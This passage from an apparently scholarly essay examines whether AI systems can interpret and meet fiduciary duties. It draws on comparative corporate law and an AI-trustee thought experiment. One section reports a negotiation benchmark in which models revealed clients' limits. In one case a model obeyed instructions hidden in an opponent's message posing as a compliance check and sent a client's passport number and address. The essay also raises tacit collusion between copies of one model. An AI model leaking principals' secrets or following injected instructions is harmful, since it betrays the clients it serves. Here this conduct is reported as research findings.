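Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, re-examined experiments in which scholars, lawyers and judges had asked language models what a contract or statute meant, or had them write whole opinions. Small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the answers, often in ways that would have altered the outcome of the case. They call this the reliability gap and argue that it is a serious weakness of language models as legal interpreters. They compare the experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Purushothama, Min and colleagues,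 who studied the instability of models' legal interpretations, also argue that nobody should treat models as authoritative without rigorous testing.

Sensitivity to wording would be a particular problem for fiduciary duties, because the fiduciary is often the one describing the facts. Suppose the uncle, as trustee, asks a model whether a trust may sell a house at a fair price to a company with family connections. His niece, describing the same sale, asks whether a trustee may sell the trust's house to himself. If the answer depends on the phrasing, the uncle can keep rewriting his question until he gets permission.

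Grimmelmann and colleagues also describe an epistemic gap, which would remain even if a model's answers were perfectly stable. Even a large, careful survey of breakfast cereal eaters wouldn't measure the sun's surface temperature. They argue that, similarly, nobody has shown that a model's predictions about text measure what a legal term means to the people who use it.

Some evidence supports these methods. Researchers have used models to estimate whether people would call various objects vehicles under a rule like Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) reports that the results correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) considers whether AI can also predict how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, a judgment close to the one the duty of prudence requires.

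The defenders' practical claims are often modest, too. Arbel and David Hoffman argued in an earlier article that models are good enough for many contract cases that now require more expensive methods. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and proposed using them as one tool among several. The defenders could also point to Klerman and Spamann's 61 judges, who disagreed with each other after reading nearly identical papers.

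Grimmelman and colleagues accept that human interpretation varies, but argue that people treat a judge's opinion as legitimate because she is supposed to have reasoned from the legal materials to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without doing so. This is a strong objection to letting a model decide a lawsuit, but a weaker one to relying on a model only to stay within settled law. When an AI adviser has to determine whether it may accept a commission, its client needs the answer to be right and won't care much how the adviser reached it.

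A more basic limitation of predicting ordinary opinion is that people may disagree with the law about loyalty. Many would probably say that the trustee in *Keech* did nothing wrong by taking a lease that the child could never have had. If so, a model that predicted ordinary opinion perfectly would get one of the most important cases in fiduciary law wrong.

Pruss and Allen start their own argument by assuming that models could one day match public opinion closely. They think a judge who relied on such models would still be making a value judgment, because she would have to decide which question to ask and how much context to include. They describe a Florida judge who struck down a pandemic rule requiring masks on public transport. The law allowed measures for "sanitation", which the judge found could mean either cleaning things or keeping them clean, according to dictionaries. She searched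 a large collection of texts, concluded that the first meaning was more common, and held that masks didn't count. Other researchers analyzed the word themselves and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Recognising a breach and acting loyally

So far, every test has asked a model to judge somebody else's conduct, which doesn't show whether the model would meet a fiduciary standard itself. Walter Salmon could probably have passed an exam on partnership law in 1922, but he didn't tell his partner, Meinhard, about the new lease.

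*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests conduct directly with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model negotiates for a simulated client over things like refunds, medical bills and the sale of a bicycle. Liu took five duties from American agency law (loyalty, keeping within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence) and turned each into checks that a computer can run on the record of a negotiation.

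The client tells the model the worst terms she will accept and a better figure that it may accept without asking her. It must consult her about anything in between. Some facts and documents are confidential. In 30% of the situations, she raises her demands partway through. The other side follows a fixed program, so every model faces the same opponent. Each of the 252 situations is run once with each of seven opponent approaches, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The approaches include false deadlines, very low offers, and instructions to the model hidden in the opponent's messages.

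If the model reveals the client's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and won't move. Liu measures the cost by scoring each agreement as

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*)

where *v* is the value of the agreement, *r* is the client's limit, and *v*\* is the best that a faithful agent could have achieved. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the client would accept a credit of $145 or more. If the best possible credit had been $185, an agreement at $165 would have scored 0.5. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model, asked for $165 and mentioned in the same message that the client would take $145. The company paid $145, for a score of zero.

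Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the model reaches an acceptable agreement, or walks away when none is possible, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. He tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios. The table lists four of the models and a simple program that Liu wrote to show that the task was possible.

| Agent | Faithful success | Reached an agreement | Revealed the client's limit | Agreed to terms below the limit |
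|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's program | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 35% | 2% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% |

Most of the models respected the client's limit but were bad at keeping it secret. Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. A client who saw only the final terms would often have missed the breach, since 29% of these agreements were still better than her limit.

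Hidden instructions were the opponent's most effective trick and raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. In one case, the opponent's message contained what looked like an automated compliance check requiring AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B sent both.

Liu also gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its fiduciary duties, but it made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against Nay's hope that telling an AI adviser to "serve as a fiduciary" would invoke a large body of learned restraint, since it comes from a single small model. A different set of instructions, from an earlier test called PrincipalBench, reduced breaches but made the model so cautious that it reached agreements in 26% of negotiations instead of 59%. Code that blocked unauthorised agreements worked almost perfectly, but it didn't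 read messages, so it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets.

The strongest current models would probably do better. Liu tested none of the leading companies' proprietary systems, and he ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or set low. The opponent was also more exploitative than most AI negotiators, which often fail to use a limit they have learned.

Liu describes SocialReasoning-Bench (2026), a test from a team at Microsoft that scores how well and how diligently agents serve their users when arranging meetings and trading in a marketplace. LoyaltyEval, published in December 2025, tests whether a model can find violations of a handbook of loyalty rules in invented scenarios. When Anthropic let AI agents trade on behalf of its employees, better models got better prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference. Beneficiaries who can't tell when an agent has served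 them badly are unlikely to complain, so an AI fiduciary's duty to account may have to include a comparison with what another agent would have achieved.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench leaves out most of what the English loyalty cases were about, because its agents have nothing to gain for themselves. The client's interests conflict with the opponent's, but nobody offers the agent a commission or a chance to buy shares for itself. Liu tests loyalty by checking whether the agent accepted terms below the client's limit, and the directors in *Regal* would have passed that test. A test closer to those cases would give an AI investment adviser a reason to favour its maker's funds and check whether it disclosed the conflict.

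Liu also had to turn standards into rules so that a computer could check the duties, and this forced him to make some legal decisions himself. At first he counted it as a breach if the agent revealed the figure it could accept without asking. After seeing some early results, he removed this from the headline score because the figure seemed more like an opening demand than a secret. That view is reasonable, but the opponent does exploit the information, and a court could reasonably have found a breach.

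### Questions without an answer key

Nay took his correct answers from court opinions, and Posner and Saran took theirs from settled law. A test built this way can measure how well a model applies what courts have already decided, but not how it would handle a question they haven't decided.

Testers could get a little closer by using cases decided after a model's training data ended. For example, they could ask a model trained on data from before March 2025 to decide *Rukhadze*. If it rejected the "but for" test, it would have correctly predicted what the seven judges decided. But the test would still treat the judges' decision as the correct answer, and that answer can change. In July 2025, a model would have been marked right for agreeing with the Court of Appeal that car dealers could owe their customers fiduciary duties. The same answer would have been marked wrong in August, after the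 Supreme Court decided *Hopcraft*.

Law professors often set exam questions that have no settled answer and grade the quality of the argument, so two students can reach opposite conclusions and both get an A. But the house buyer and seller from earlier, who are both taking advice from copies of the same AI model, need to know whether the copies have a conflict of interest. If two systems give different answers, a tester can grade their arguments but has no ruling to check the answers against.

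## Places where fiduciary duties had few courts to develop them

Several countries wrote fiduciary duties into their statutes before their courts had decided many cases about them. Shareholders in some of these countries could hardly get a case heard, and judges in others made little use of the new wording. These countries probably offer the closest available evidence of how much a phrase such as "duty of loyalty" settles when few judges are interpreting it.

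### Who finishes an incomplete law

*Fiduciary Duty in Transitional Civil Law Jurisdictions* (Pistor and Xu, 2002) starts from the point, also made by Hart, that lawmakers can't foresee every case. The law of theft, for example, was fairly settled by the mid-nineteenth century. Then people began to take electricity without paying for it, and somebody had to decide whether that was theft. Pistor and Xu call the authority to make such decisions residual lawmaking power. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it when something unexpected happens, but the people bound by a statute can't, so a legal system has to give this power to someone.

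A legislature changes the law for the future but doesn't usually enforce it. A regulator writes rules in advance and can open investigations and impose fines without waiting for a complaint. A court waits until somebody sues, then decides what the law required in past events. A country can make suing so difficult that the parties have to settle matters among themselves.

Pistor and Xu argue that the choice between courts and regulators depends on how incomplete the law is, whether lawmakers can describe the harmful acts in advance at a reasonable cost, and how much harm those acts are likely to cause. Courts only need to apply the law when it is nearly complete, but when it is very incomplete, regulators are better at preventing acts that are both dangerous and easy to describe. For example, a company that lies when it sells shares can frighten investors away from the whole market, and a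 regulator can list the facts that every company must publish.

Fiduciary duties are very incomplete too, but disloyal acts are hard to list in advance, and a regulator who tried would probably forbid many useful deals. Pistor and Xu also expect the harm to stay mostly within one company, where a court can compensate shareholders afterwards. For both reasons, they give the power to courts. Their assumption about harm fits a single board of directors better than an AI adviser with five million clients.

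Pistor and Xu point to Delaware for support. Companies incorporated there had higher market values than those incorporated elsewhere in the United States, even though Delaware's statute protected shareholders rather weakly. They credit the state's courts, whose many decisions specified directors' duties in far more detail than the statute did.

### Poland, Russia and Germany

Polish company law in the 1990s was based on a 1933 commercial code. The code made directors liable for damage they caused by failing to show the care of a "diligent trader", a phrase it didn't define. Shareholders could sue on the company's behalf only if the company had known the facts for more than a year and done nothing. When Pistor and Xu looked for cases, the Polish Supreme Court had never ruled on the standard for a publicly traded company.

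In 1998, the Court of Appeal in Katowice decided a case about board members' duties. Bank Śląski had sold shares to the public in 1994 through its own brokerage house, which ran largely independently under the supervision of one board member. Far more people applied for shares than the bank had prepared for, and the securities regulator fined it for poor internal procedures. A shareholder wanted the other board members to repay the fine. They replied that they had done their duty by assigning a colleague to supervise the brokerage house.

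The appeal court disagreed. According to its official summary, a diligent trader is foresighted, conscientious and careful, and takes "all possible factual or legal measures" to meet his obligations. Taken literally, that would make directors liable for almost anything that went wrong. Pistor and Xu complain that the court replaced one vague phrase with several others. The board members learned that delegation hadn't protected them, but other directors still couldn't tell how closely they had to watch a colleague.

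Russia tried to rely on judges as little as possible. Its 1996 company law, which two American law professors helped draft, set out in detail when a director had an "interest" in a deal, such as when he or a close relative held 20% of the voting shares in the other company. A director with an interest had to disclose it, and the disinterested directors had to approve the deal. The law also contained a general duty to act reasonably and in good faith. By 2001 Russia's highest commercial court had dealt with several cases under the detailed rules but none on the meaning of the general duty.

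Courts still had to interpret the detailed rules. The general director of a company called Informenergo had an interest in another firm that was either acquiring part of a building from Informenergo or selling part of one to it. He authorised somebody else to sign the contract. A lower court found no conflict of interest because he was neither a party to the deal nor anyone's representative in it, but the highest commercial court reversed the decision. In another case, a director acquired 20% of a supplier within a month after his company signed a large contract with it. The court held that the deal had not needed shareholders' approval because the conflict arose later. A judge applying a general duty of loyalty might have asked whether the director was already planning to buy the stake when the contract was signed.

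Russian shareholders sued under detailed rules that let them ask a court to cancel a deal, and every plaintiff in the court's survey of such cases did so. It was unclear whether shareholders could sue a director for damages at all. The remedy may therefore explain some of the difference in lawsuits that Pistor and Xu attribute to the rules' clearer wording.

German law gives a better comparison, because access to the courts varied within one country. Managers of public companies had to act as diligent entrepreneurs, but to enforce this, shareholders first had to try to persuade the supervisory board to sue. They also had to meet a 10% threshold, reduced to 5% in 1998. Courts therefore rarely had a chance to define these managers' duties. Managers of private limited companies were easier to sue, and courts developed extensive case law on their duties.

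Case law also grew out of shareholders' challenges to decisions taken at shareholders' meetings. In the *Linotype* case (1988), a majority shareholder wanted part of the company's business but couldn't get the unanimous consent that a merger required. It voted to liquidate the company instead, after discussing with the managers which assets it would take and at what value. The German Supreme Court held that the majority shareholder had been disloyal to the minority, who had no chance to take part in the deal or buy the assets themselves.

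Seven years later, in *Girmes*, the same court held that minority shareholders could also breach the duty of loyalty. A failing company needed to reduce its capital, and the editor of a shareholders' journal collected enough votes to block the plan because he wanted better terms. The company went bankrupt, and the court ruled that blocking the rescue had breached a duty to the other shareholders. Pistor and Xu observe that German judges used loyalty to soften a rigid statute, while Delaware judges used it to protect shareholders under a permissive one. Someone who had read only Delaware's opinions might not have predicted *Girmes*.

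These findings come from a small number of cases. Pistor and Xu couldn't get trial court decisions from Poland or Russia, and they warn that the few rulings they found may not indicate later trends. In Germany, large shareholders often watched managers closely, so there may have been less reason to sue. That explanation fits private companies less well, because they also tend to have powerful owners yet produced plenty of cases.

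### Japan's duty of loyalty

Japan provides a longer test. In 1950, under strong American influence, it added a clause to its Commercial Code requiring directors to "carry out their work loyally in the interests of the corporation". West (2001), in *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law*, notes that the revised Japanese code and the American Model Business Corporation Act were both drawn that year from the same 1933 Illinois statute. The two laws diverged over the next fifty years.

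Japanese lawyers rarely used the loyalty clause in court. Tamaruya and Yukioka (2020) report in *The Japanese Law of Fiduciaries from Comparative and Transnational Perspectives* that the clause first served as an independent ground of liability in 1989, thirty-nine years after its enactment.

Japanese judges were willing to develop the law on conflicts of interest, but they did it by stretching older, more specific rules. In 1963 the Supreme Court considered a director who had sold company property in collusion with the buyer. He had the formal authority to sell, but the court let the company cancel the sale if the buyer knew he was acting for himself. In 1968 it considered a director who had made his company take over his personal debt. The code restricted deals between a director and his company. The court extended the restriction to this deal, which was between the company and the director's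 creditor, and the legislature added that extension to the code in 1981.

In 1970, Japan's Supreme Court said that the loyalty clause "merely clarifies" the existing duty of care and imposes no separate, higher duty. *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law* (Taoka, 2019) explains that no director in the case had a conflict of interest. A shareholder was challenging a political donation by the company, and the court made the remark only to reject his argument that loyalty demanded more than care. Taoka thinks it debatable whether the decision should count as a precedent on how the two duties are related. But in 2008 the Supreme Court still described some directors' careless financing of another business as a breach of both duties, although nobody had a conflict of interest.

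This reading left out much of what loyalty means in England and the United States. Tamaruya and Yukioka say that Japanese courts were slow to develop a doctrine on business opportunities that belong to the company, or to make disloyal directors hand over their profits. When Japan reformed its trust law in 2006, the drafters considered making disloyal trustees hand over their profits, but rejected the idea because Japanese civil law compensates people for their losses. On that principle, the child in *Keech v Sandford* would have had a weak claim, since he could never have had the lease.

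In 1993 Japan reduced the fees for shareholders' derivative suits. District courts had 73 such suits pending that year and 202 by 2002. The best known concerned Daiwa Bank, whose New York trader Toshihide Iguchi had hidden losses of $1.1 billion. He was in charge of both trading and the safekeeping of customers' securities, so he could sell the securities to conceal the losses. In September 2000 the Osaka District Court ordered eleven current and former directors to pay $775 million, partly for failing to set up internal controls that could have caught him (Aronson 2003, *Reconsidering the Importance of Law in Japanese Corporate Governance*). The ruling gave Japanese boards a much clearer idea of what care required. It also alarmed the business community, and in 2001 the legislature let companies limit what careless directors had to pay.

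Cheaper suits did much less to develop the duty of loyalty than the duty of care. Kanda, in *Understanding Recent Trends Regarding the Liability of Managers and Directors*, reported many new decisions on care by late 2003, but no distinctive case law on loyalty. The 1970 decision and the available remedies may help explain this. A shareholder has little reason to sue over a secret profit if the company can recover only what it lost. Some conflict rules had the opposite problem, because they made directors liable even if they had not been careless. In a 2002 case Kanda describes, the Osaka court held that a company's loan to an affiliate through a third party wasn't self-dealing. Kanda thinks the court was avoiding that strict liability.

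A lack of access to American law doesn't explain why Japan's loyalty clause had so little effect. Japanese lawyers could have read American opinions on loyalty throughout these years, and some knew American law very well. Two Tokyo professors who had spent time at Harvard campaigned from the early 1970s for more American-style shareholder suits. Japanese courts could also borrow American doctrine when they wanted to, and they later adopted their own version of the business judgment rule.

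South Korea added a duty of loyalty to its Commercial Code in 1998, and Taiwan added one to its Company Act in 2001. The duty's implications remain unclear in both places, according to *Japanese, East Asian, and Transnational Fiduciary Orders* (2023).

### China after 2005

China's 1993 Company Act required directors to perform their duties faithfully and forbade specific abuses, such as taking bribes. That year nine state-owned enterprises were preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, where investors doubted that they would be well protected. Chinese officials wrote to the Hong Kong regulator that the "obligation of honesty" owed by Chinese companies had "the same type of meaning as a fiduciary duty under Hong Kong law". They were trying to give a new phrase meaning by pointing to Hong Kong's case law, much as a developer might by telling an AI system to act as a fiduciary.

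In 2005 China adopted general duties of loyalty and care. The next section of the law listed forbidden acts, including self-dealing and taking the company's business opportunities, and ended with a catch-all for other disloyal acts. Pistor and Xu had recommended almost exactly this design three years earlier. They thought a list of typical breaches would help inexperienced judges, as long as the law also required them to treat similar acts the same way. Russia's drafters had tried to include such a provision, but the legislature rejected it.

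In *Legal Transplant as a Device of Legal Change in Transitional Economies*, Deng (2022) studied decisions from the Supreme People's Court and courts in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. She found that Chinese courts took the initiative in interpreting fiduciary duties and applied them much as common-law courts do. This is evidence that fiduciary duties can become established outside the common law, and without centuries of local cases first. However, the four cities are among China's richest, and judges elsewhere may have less experience with company disputes.

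Chinese judges also had some control over which disputes they heard. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to temporarily refuse investors' compensation claims in securities cases, and the next year it allowed claims about false statements. Deng's findings are good evidence that courts can develop an imported duty quickly, but little evidence of what the statute would have achieved if nobody had interpreted it.

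### American brokers and arbitration

In all these countries, people who couldn't get a court to interpret a duty usually couldn't get one to enforce it either. Disputes between American brokers and their customers come closer to separating interpretation from enforcement, because customers still had a way to recover money after they lost access to the courts.

Eugene and Julia McMahon accused their broker at Shearson of trading excessively in their accounts. Their customer agreement contained an arbitration clause, and in *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987) the US Supreme Court held that they had to arbitrate their federal securities fraud claims. Such clauses became standard, and most customers' disputes now go to arbitrators at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The arbitrators normally give reasons only if both sides ask for them, and later panels don't have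 to follow their decisions. Courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, so they seldom decide whether a broker behaved properly.

Arbitrators have therefore resolved thousands of disputes while adding very little to the public law on what brokers owe their customers. It's harder to say how much this has weakened that law, since nobody knows what the courts would have decided. Courts still hear class actions and cases brought by regulators. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend investments. Some of the missing law has come from a regulator, though under Pistor and Xu's theory, courts would do most of this work.

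### Norms, banks and ministries

Lawsuits may also be scarce because people have less need to sue. Milhaupt (1996), in *A Relational Theory of Japanese Corporate Governance*, notes that enforcement can come from contracts and other human relationships as well as from the state. In the usual account of postwar Japan, a company's main bank monitored its managers, friendly companies held each other's shares, and ministries informally guided whole industries.

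Kanda uses invented numbers to show why a country might not change its law. Suppose one country has a rule worth 100 that costs 50 to enforce, for a net value of 50. Another has a better rule, worth 120, that costs 80 to enforce, for a net value of 40. If something else, such as monitoring by banks, adds 10 in the second country, it is no worse off than the first and has no reason to change. Few lawsuits and a vague duty of loyalty could therefore be part of a system that worked reasonably well.

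Scholars dispute whether Japan had such a system. Mark Ramseyer, an American specialist in Japanese law whom Aronson cites, calls the main bank a myth. Others argue that banks watched companies mainly to protect their own loans rather than to look after shareholders. Directors were nearly all former employees, and many people saw the company as a community of employees. Even if these arrangements restrained managers, they served somewhat different people from those company law was supposed to protect.

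Ministries could also be poor substitutes for courts. After Iguchi confessed in July 1995, Daiwa's president and other executives told Ministry of Finance officials over dinner. They didn't tell American regulators until mid-September, although American rules allowed them thirty days at most. The bank had to close its American business and paid a $340 million fine. In the shareholders' suit, the directors argued that their duty to obey the law didn't extend to foreign law. The Osaka court rejected this and criticised them for relying on informal talks with the government instead of using their own judgment. By the standards of Japanese banking at the time, they may well have thought that consulting the ministry was prudent.

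### An AI fiduciary that needs no threat of suit

If an AI fiduciary complied with every clear duty, whether or not anyone could sue, much of what went wrong in these countries would matter less. A Polish shareholder wouldn't have to wait a year to sue over a plain breach, because the AI fiduciary wouldn't commit one. It would disclose a Russian-style conflict of interest even if it didn't expect a court to cancel the deal. Liu's results make this level of compliance a generous assumption, but it helps separate enforcing clear duties from working out what unclear ones require.

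An AI system willing to obey the law would still have to find out what the unclear duties meant. Bank Śląski's board members could have been willing to obey the law and still not known whether they could leave the brokerage house to a colleague. An AI system that hands part of its work to another AI system faces a similar question. It could read far more foreign cases than those board members did, and might conclude from Delaware's gross negligence test that directors who delegate sensibly are safe from liability, but the Katowice court took a stricter view. Reading more opinions would help the system see the possible answers but wouldn't give it authority to choose Delaware's answer for Poland.

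Removing the threat of suit could also change which rule is best. In Kanda's example, if enforcement cost nothing, the first country would do better to adopt the rule worth 120. If people could check an AI trustee's reasoning, Lord Eldon's case for strict rules would be weaker, and people might prefer a more lenient rule that let the trustee make an unusual deal when the beneficiary clearly gained. Existing cases would be a poor guide to that rule, because the judges were dealing with trustees who could hide their motives.

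Finally, lawsuits draw attention to unanswered questions. The *Girmes* court ruled on minority shareholders' duties because people who had lost money complained. An AI fiduciary that obeyed every clear duty would give its beneficiaries fewer reasons to complain, and some might never notice that it was also answering the unclear questions for them.

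## Who could decide a question no court has answered

Suppose the uncle retires, and a bank's AI system takes over as trustee for his fourteen-year-old niece. The house needs a new roof that the trust can't afford, so the AI trustee plans to sell the house. A dentist offers £400,000 through her estate agency's AI agent. The bank and the agency use copies of the same model. The copies share no memory, neither earns a commission, and the model's developer collects the same fees whether or not the sale goes through. Is the sale self-dealing, meaning a deal in which the trustee is on both sides?

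No court seems to have answered this question. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises a simpler version, in which one company develops and operates both the buyer's agent and the seller's, and says policymakers will have to consider collusion between the two agents. It also quotes an earlier complaint that there is little law on fiduciaries with conflicting obligations.

### What the conflict rules assume

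Under *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 802*, the Massachusetts statute on trustees' loyalty, a beneficiary can cancel a sale that the trustee made "for the trustee's own personal account" or one affected by a conflict between the trustee's duties and his "personal interests". Exceptions include sales that a court has approved. The AI trustee has no account and arguably no personal interests, so the statute, read literally, allows the sale to the dentist.

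But the statute was written with people in mind, and people seldom favour a buyer unless they gain from it. Two copies of a model could harm the niece without gaining anything. Each might predict that the other will accept the midpoint between their opening figures, and they would settle there at once, when a different agent would have held out for £420,000. If both miss that the garden is big enough to build on, the negotiation won't reveal it.

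Lawyers would normally look for collusion here. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that lawyers distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate, and that this distinction may not work for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from ours. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests that companies may have to build walls between their services to avoid conflicts of interest. The bank's and the agency's copies already have a wall between them because they share no memory, but it doesn't stop them from reasoning alike.

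Another part of the statutes fits a little better. The Colorado Revised Statutes, in *C.R.S. Section 15-5-802*, allow a sale between two trusts that have the same trustee, as long as it is fair to the beneficiaries. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes publishes nearly the same wording. A trustee who sells one trust's house to another trust gains nothing personally, yet lawmakers still required fairness, presumably because the same person was setting the price for both sides. The dentist's purchase looks much like this if the two copies count as one trustee, but if they count as two, the trustee is selling to a stranger. The statutes have no rule for counting trustees because counting them had never been difficult.

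Human comparisons don't settle the question either. The Uniform Trust Code, the model law behind these statutes, presumes a conflict when a trustee sells to a sibling, but not when the buyer's lawyer went to the same law school as the trustee. The copies are far more alike than siblings, but they have none of the affection or shared money that makes sales between siblings suspicious.

One adviser can sometimes serve both sides well. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a language model that owes duties to both parties. It learns each side's interests in confidence, then proposes terms that take effect only if both accept. That works for adults who can refuse. It wouldn't work for the niece, because she is too young to accept or refuse and the person who would normally do it for her is the trustee.

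### Whether the answer already exists

If the law already contains an answer, the AI trustee only has to find it; otherwise, someone with the authority to supply one must do so. Three famous accounts of law differ on which is the case.

In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He was thinking of a client who wants to know what will happen to him. On this view, a lawyer who tells the bank that a court would probably cancel the sale has told it what the law is.

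The main objection, which Hart pressed, is that Holmes's account makes no sense for a judge. She can't find out whether the sale is self-dealing by predicting her own ruling. The account also doesn't apply once the courts have gone, because there are no rulings left to predict. The AI trustee could try to predict what the UK Supreme Court of 2025 would have decided, but nobody could check the prediction. Somebody would also have to choose that court and that year over all the others, and no prediction can justify the choice.

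Hart thought that settled law doesn't answer every case. In a case like this one, a judge must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives" (quoted in Caputo 2025, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). She has to weigh the competing interests and the rule's social aims, but two careful judges could still choose differently without either being mistaken about the law.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, objected that this lets judges make new law and apply it to people who couldn't have known about it when they acted. If the niece's new guardian has the sale cancelled, the dentist loses her house under a rule that didn't exist when she bought it. Hart could reply that someone has to lose, and that pretending the rule was there all along wouldn't help the dentist. For an AI trustee without courts, Hart's account means that someone needs the authority to choose. Pistor and Xu call this authority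 residual lawmaking power, and being good at law doesn't confer it.

Dworkin thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer. Caputo describes Dworkin's method in two steps. A judge first lists theories that would decide the case and discards those that don't fit the precedents or don't state a principle of justice. She then picks the remaining theory that shows the whole body of law in its best moral light.

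For the sale to the dentist, she might start with three theories:

1. An honest trustee may sell to anyone.
2. Loyalty forbids only unauthorised gains.
3. Loyalty forbids unauthorised gains, and also entitles the beneficiary to a bargainer who thinks independently of the other side.

The first theory fails because the trustee in *Keech* was honest and still lost. The other two fit *Keech*, *Regal*, *Boardman* and *Rukhadze*, since the fiduciaries who lost those cases had all made a profit. Dworkin's judge then looks beyond these cases to the Colorado rule on sales between two trusts, which requires fairness even from a trustee who gains nothing. That rule fits the second theory poorly and supports the third.

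The last step is to ask which theory makes fiduciary law look better. The third theory protects a child who can't check the bargain. It would also block many harmless sales, including some to the buyer who would have paid the most.

The main objection to this last step, which Caputo gives, is that telling judges to follow justice is an empty command unless people agree on what justice means. Dworkin partly conceded this. He accepted that each judge would rely on a largely personal working conception of law, and that some of her judgments would be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". He still believed that one of the judges could be right. If so, an AI system that read the cases well enough might find the answer to the two-copies question by itself.

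Even then, people would need a reason to accept its reading over someone else's. The dentist's agent could offer a second opinion, but it is a copy of the trustee and would probably agree, so the niece would learn almost nothing from its agreement.

### Where a model gets its idea of justice

Caputo argues that AI training resembles Dworkin's two steps. A model first learns patterns from an enormous body of text, much as a judge looks for theories that fit the precedents. Developers then train it to prefer, among its plausible answers, those that satisfy certain principles. One such method, Constitutional AI from the company Anthropic, uses a written list of principles. Caputo compares this second stage to Dworkin's search for the theory that shows the law in its best moral light.

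As he points out, the parallel is loose in one respect, because Dworkin's judge rejects a theory that states no principle of justice, however well it fits past decisions, while a model in its first stage of training absorbs almost anything.

The written principles have the same weakness as Dworkin's. Researchers at Anthropic tested a model trained on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. It behaved quite well, but they warned that the AI system has to interpret such an instruction itself, drawing on whatever its training text happened to contain. Telling the AI trustee to be "loyal" has the same problem.

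Anthropic also asked about 1,000 members of the public to propose and vote on principles, which the researchers reduced to a list of 75. About half of that list overlapped with the company's own. But it included only the majority's principles, even on questions where two groups of participants strongly disagreed. Caputo would add higher-order principles for resolving conflicts between values, and have people decide concrete cases to show what they mean by each principle.

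So in the sale to the dentist, the AI trustee's sense of which theory looks best comes largely from the company that trained it, and that company has a stake in the answer. Its fees don't depend on this sale, but if loyalty forbade deals between copies of the same model, each new customer would make the model less useful to the others. This stake could matter even if the company does nothing dishonest, because it might never get round to questioning a convenient answer.

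Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI systems could not yet reason effectively in Dworkin's way, though they expected this to change. Better reasoning would help the trustee find theories and test them against the cases, but the trustee would still be applying principles that somebody else had picked.

### What human trustees do when they are unsure

A human trustee with this problem has several places to turn. In England she can ask a court for directions before she acts. The judgment in *Public Trustee v Cooper* (2001) sorted such applications into four kinds:

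- The trustee asks whether the law and the trust document give her the power to do something.
- She knows she has the power and has decided to use it, but the decision is so momentous that she wants the court's blessing.
- She hands the decision to the court, for example because she has a conflict of interest.
- She has already acted, and someone is attacking what she did.

When a trustee asks a court to bless a sale, the judge checks that she really formed her view, that a reasonable trustee could have reached it, and that no conflict of interest tainted it. He doesn't decide whether the sale is a good idea. The AI trustee couldn't satisfy the last check, because its question is whether it has a conflict. It would have to ask the court to answer that legal question or to take over the decision about the sale.

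A neater solution is available in Colorado and Kansas, where a court can appoint a special fiduciary, a temporary outsider who decides on a proposed deal that might break the loyalty rules. The bank could then leave the sale to someone who uses a different model or no model.

Trustees can also ask the beneficiary to consent to the conflict. An adult who understands it can do so, as the board did for Garton in *Regal*. The niece is a child, so a court would normally have to approve on her behalf. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duty of loyalty* provision accepts either court approval or an out-of-court settlement agreement, and American law often lets a parent sign such an agreement for a child. But consent has to be informed, and it would be hard to explain to her parents how alike the two copies are in the ways that matter, because the copies' developer may not know.

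Finally, some trust documents name a protector, a person with powers such as replacing the trustee or vetoing a sale, which she can use without going to court. She can't decide what loyalty means for any other trust, though, and lawyers disagree about how far she owes fiduciary duties herself. If she and the family dispute those duties, they need a court to settle it.

All of these depend on a judge except the protector's veto and the family's agreement, and even those two work partly because the parties know a judge could intervene.

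### Five possible deciders

Without courts, someone else would have to decide the question of the two copies. The main candidates differ in how a dispute reaches them and in what they leave behind for the next trustee.

| Who decides | Who can bring the dispute | Independence | Guidance for later cases | Who enforces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI trustee | Nobody has to | None | Whatever reasons it records | The trustee itself |
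| A separate AI tribunal | Anyone its founders admit, very cheaply | Depends on the model and who runs it | Published reasons, if its founders require them | Banks and land registries that accept its orders |
| Human arbitrators | People covered by an arbitration agreement | Usually good, though large firms are repeat customers | Little, since most awards are private | Courts, at present |
| A citizen panel | Whoever chooses its cases | Good, except from its organisers | A growing set of decided cases | The developer that trains on its decisions |
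| A legislature or regulator | Nobody can insist on an answer | Exposed to lobbying | General rules | Officials, through fines and licences |

#### The AI trustee itself

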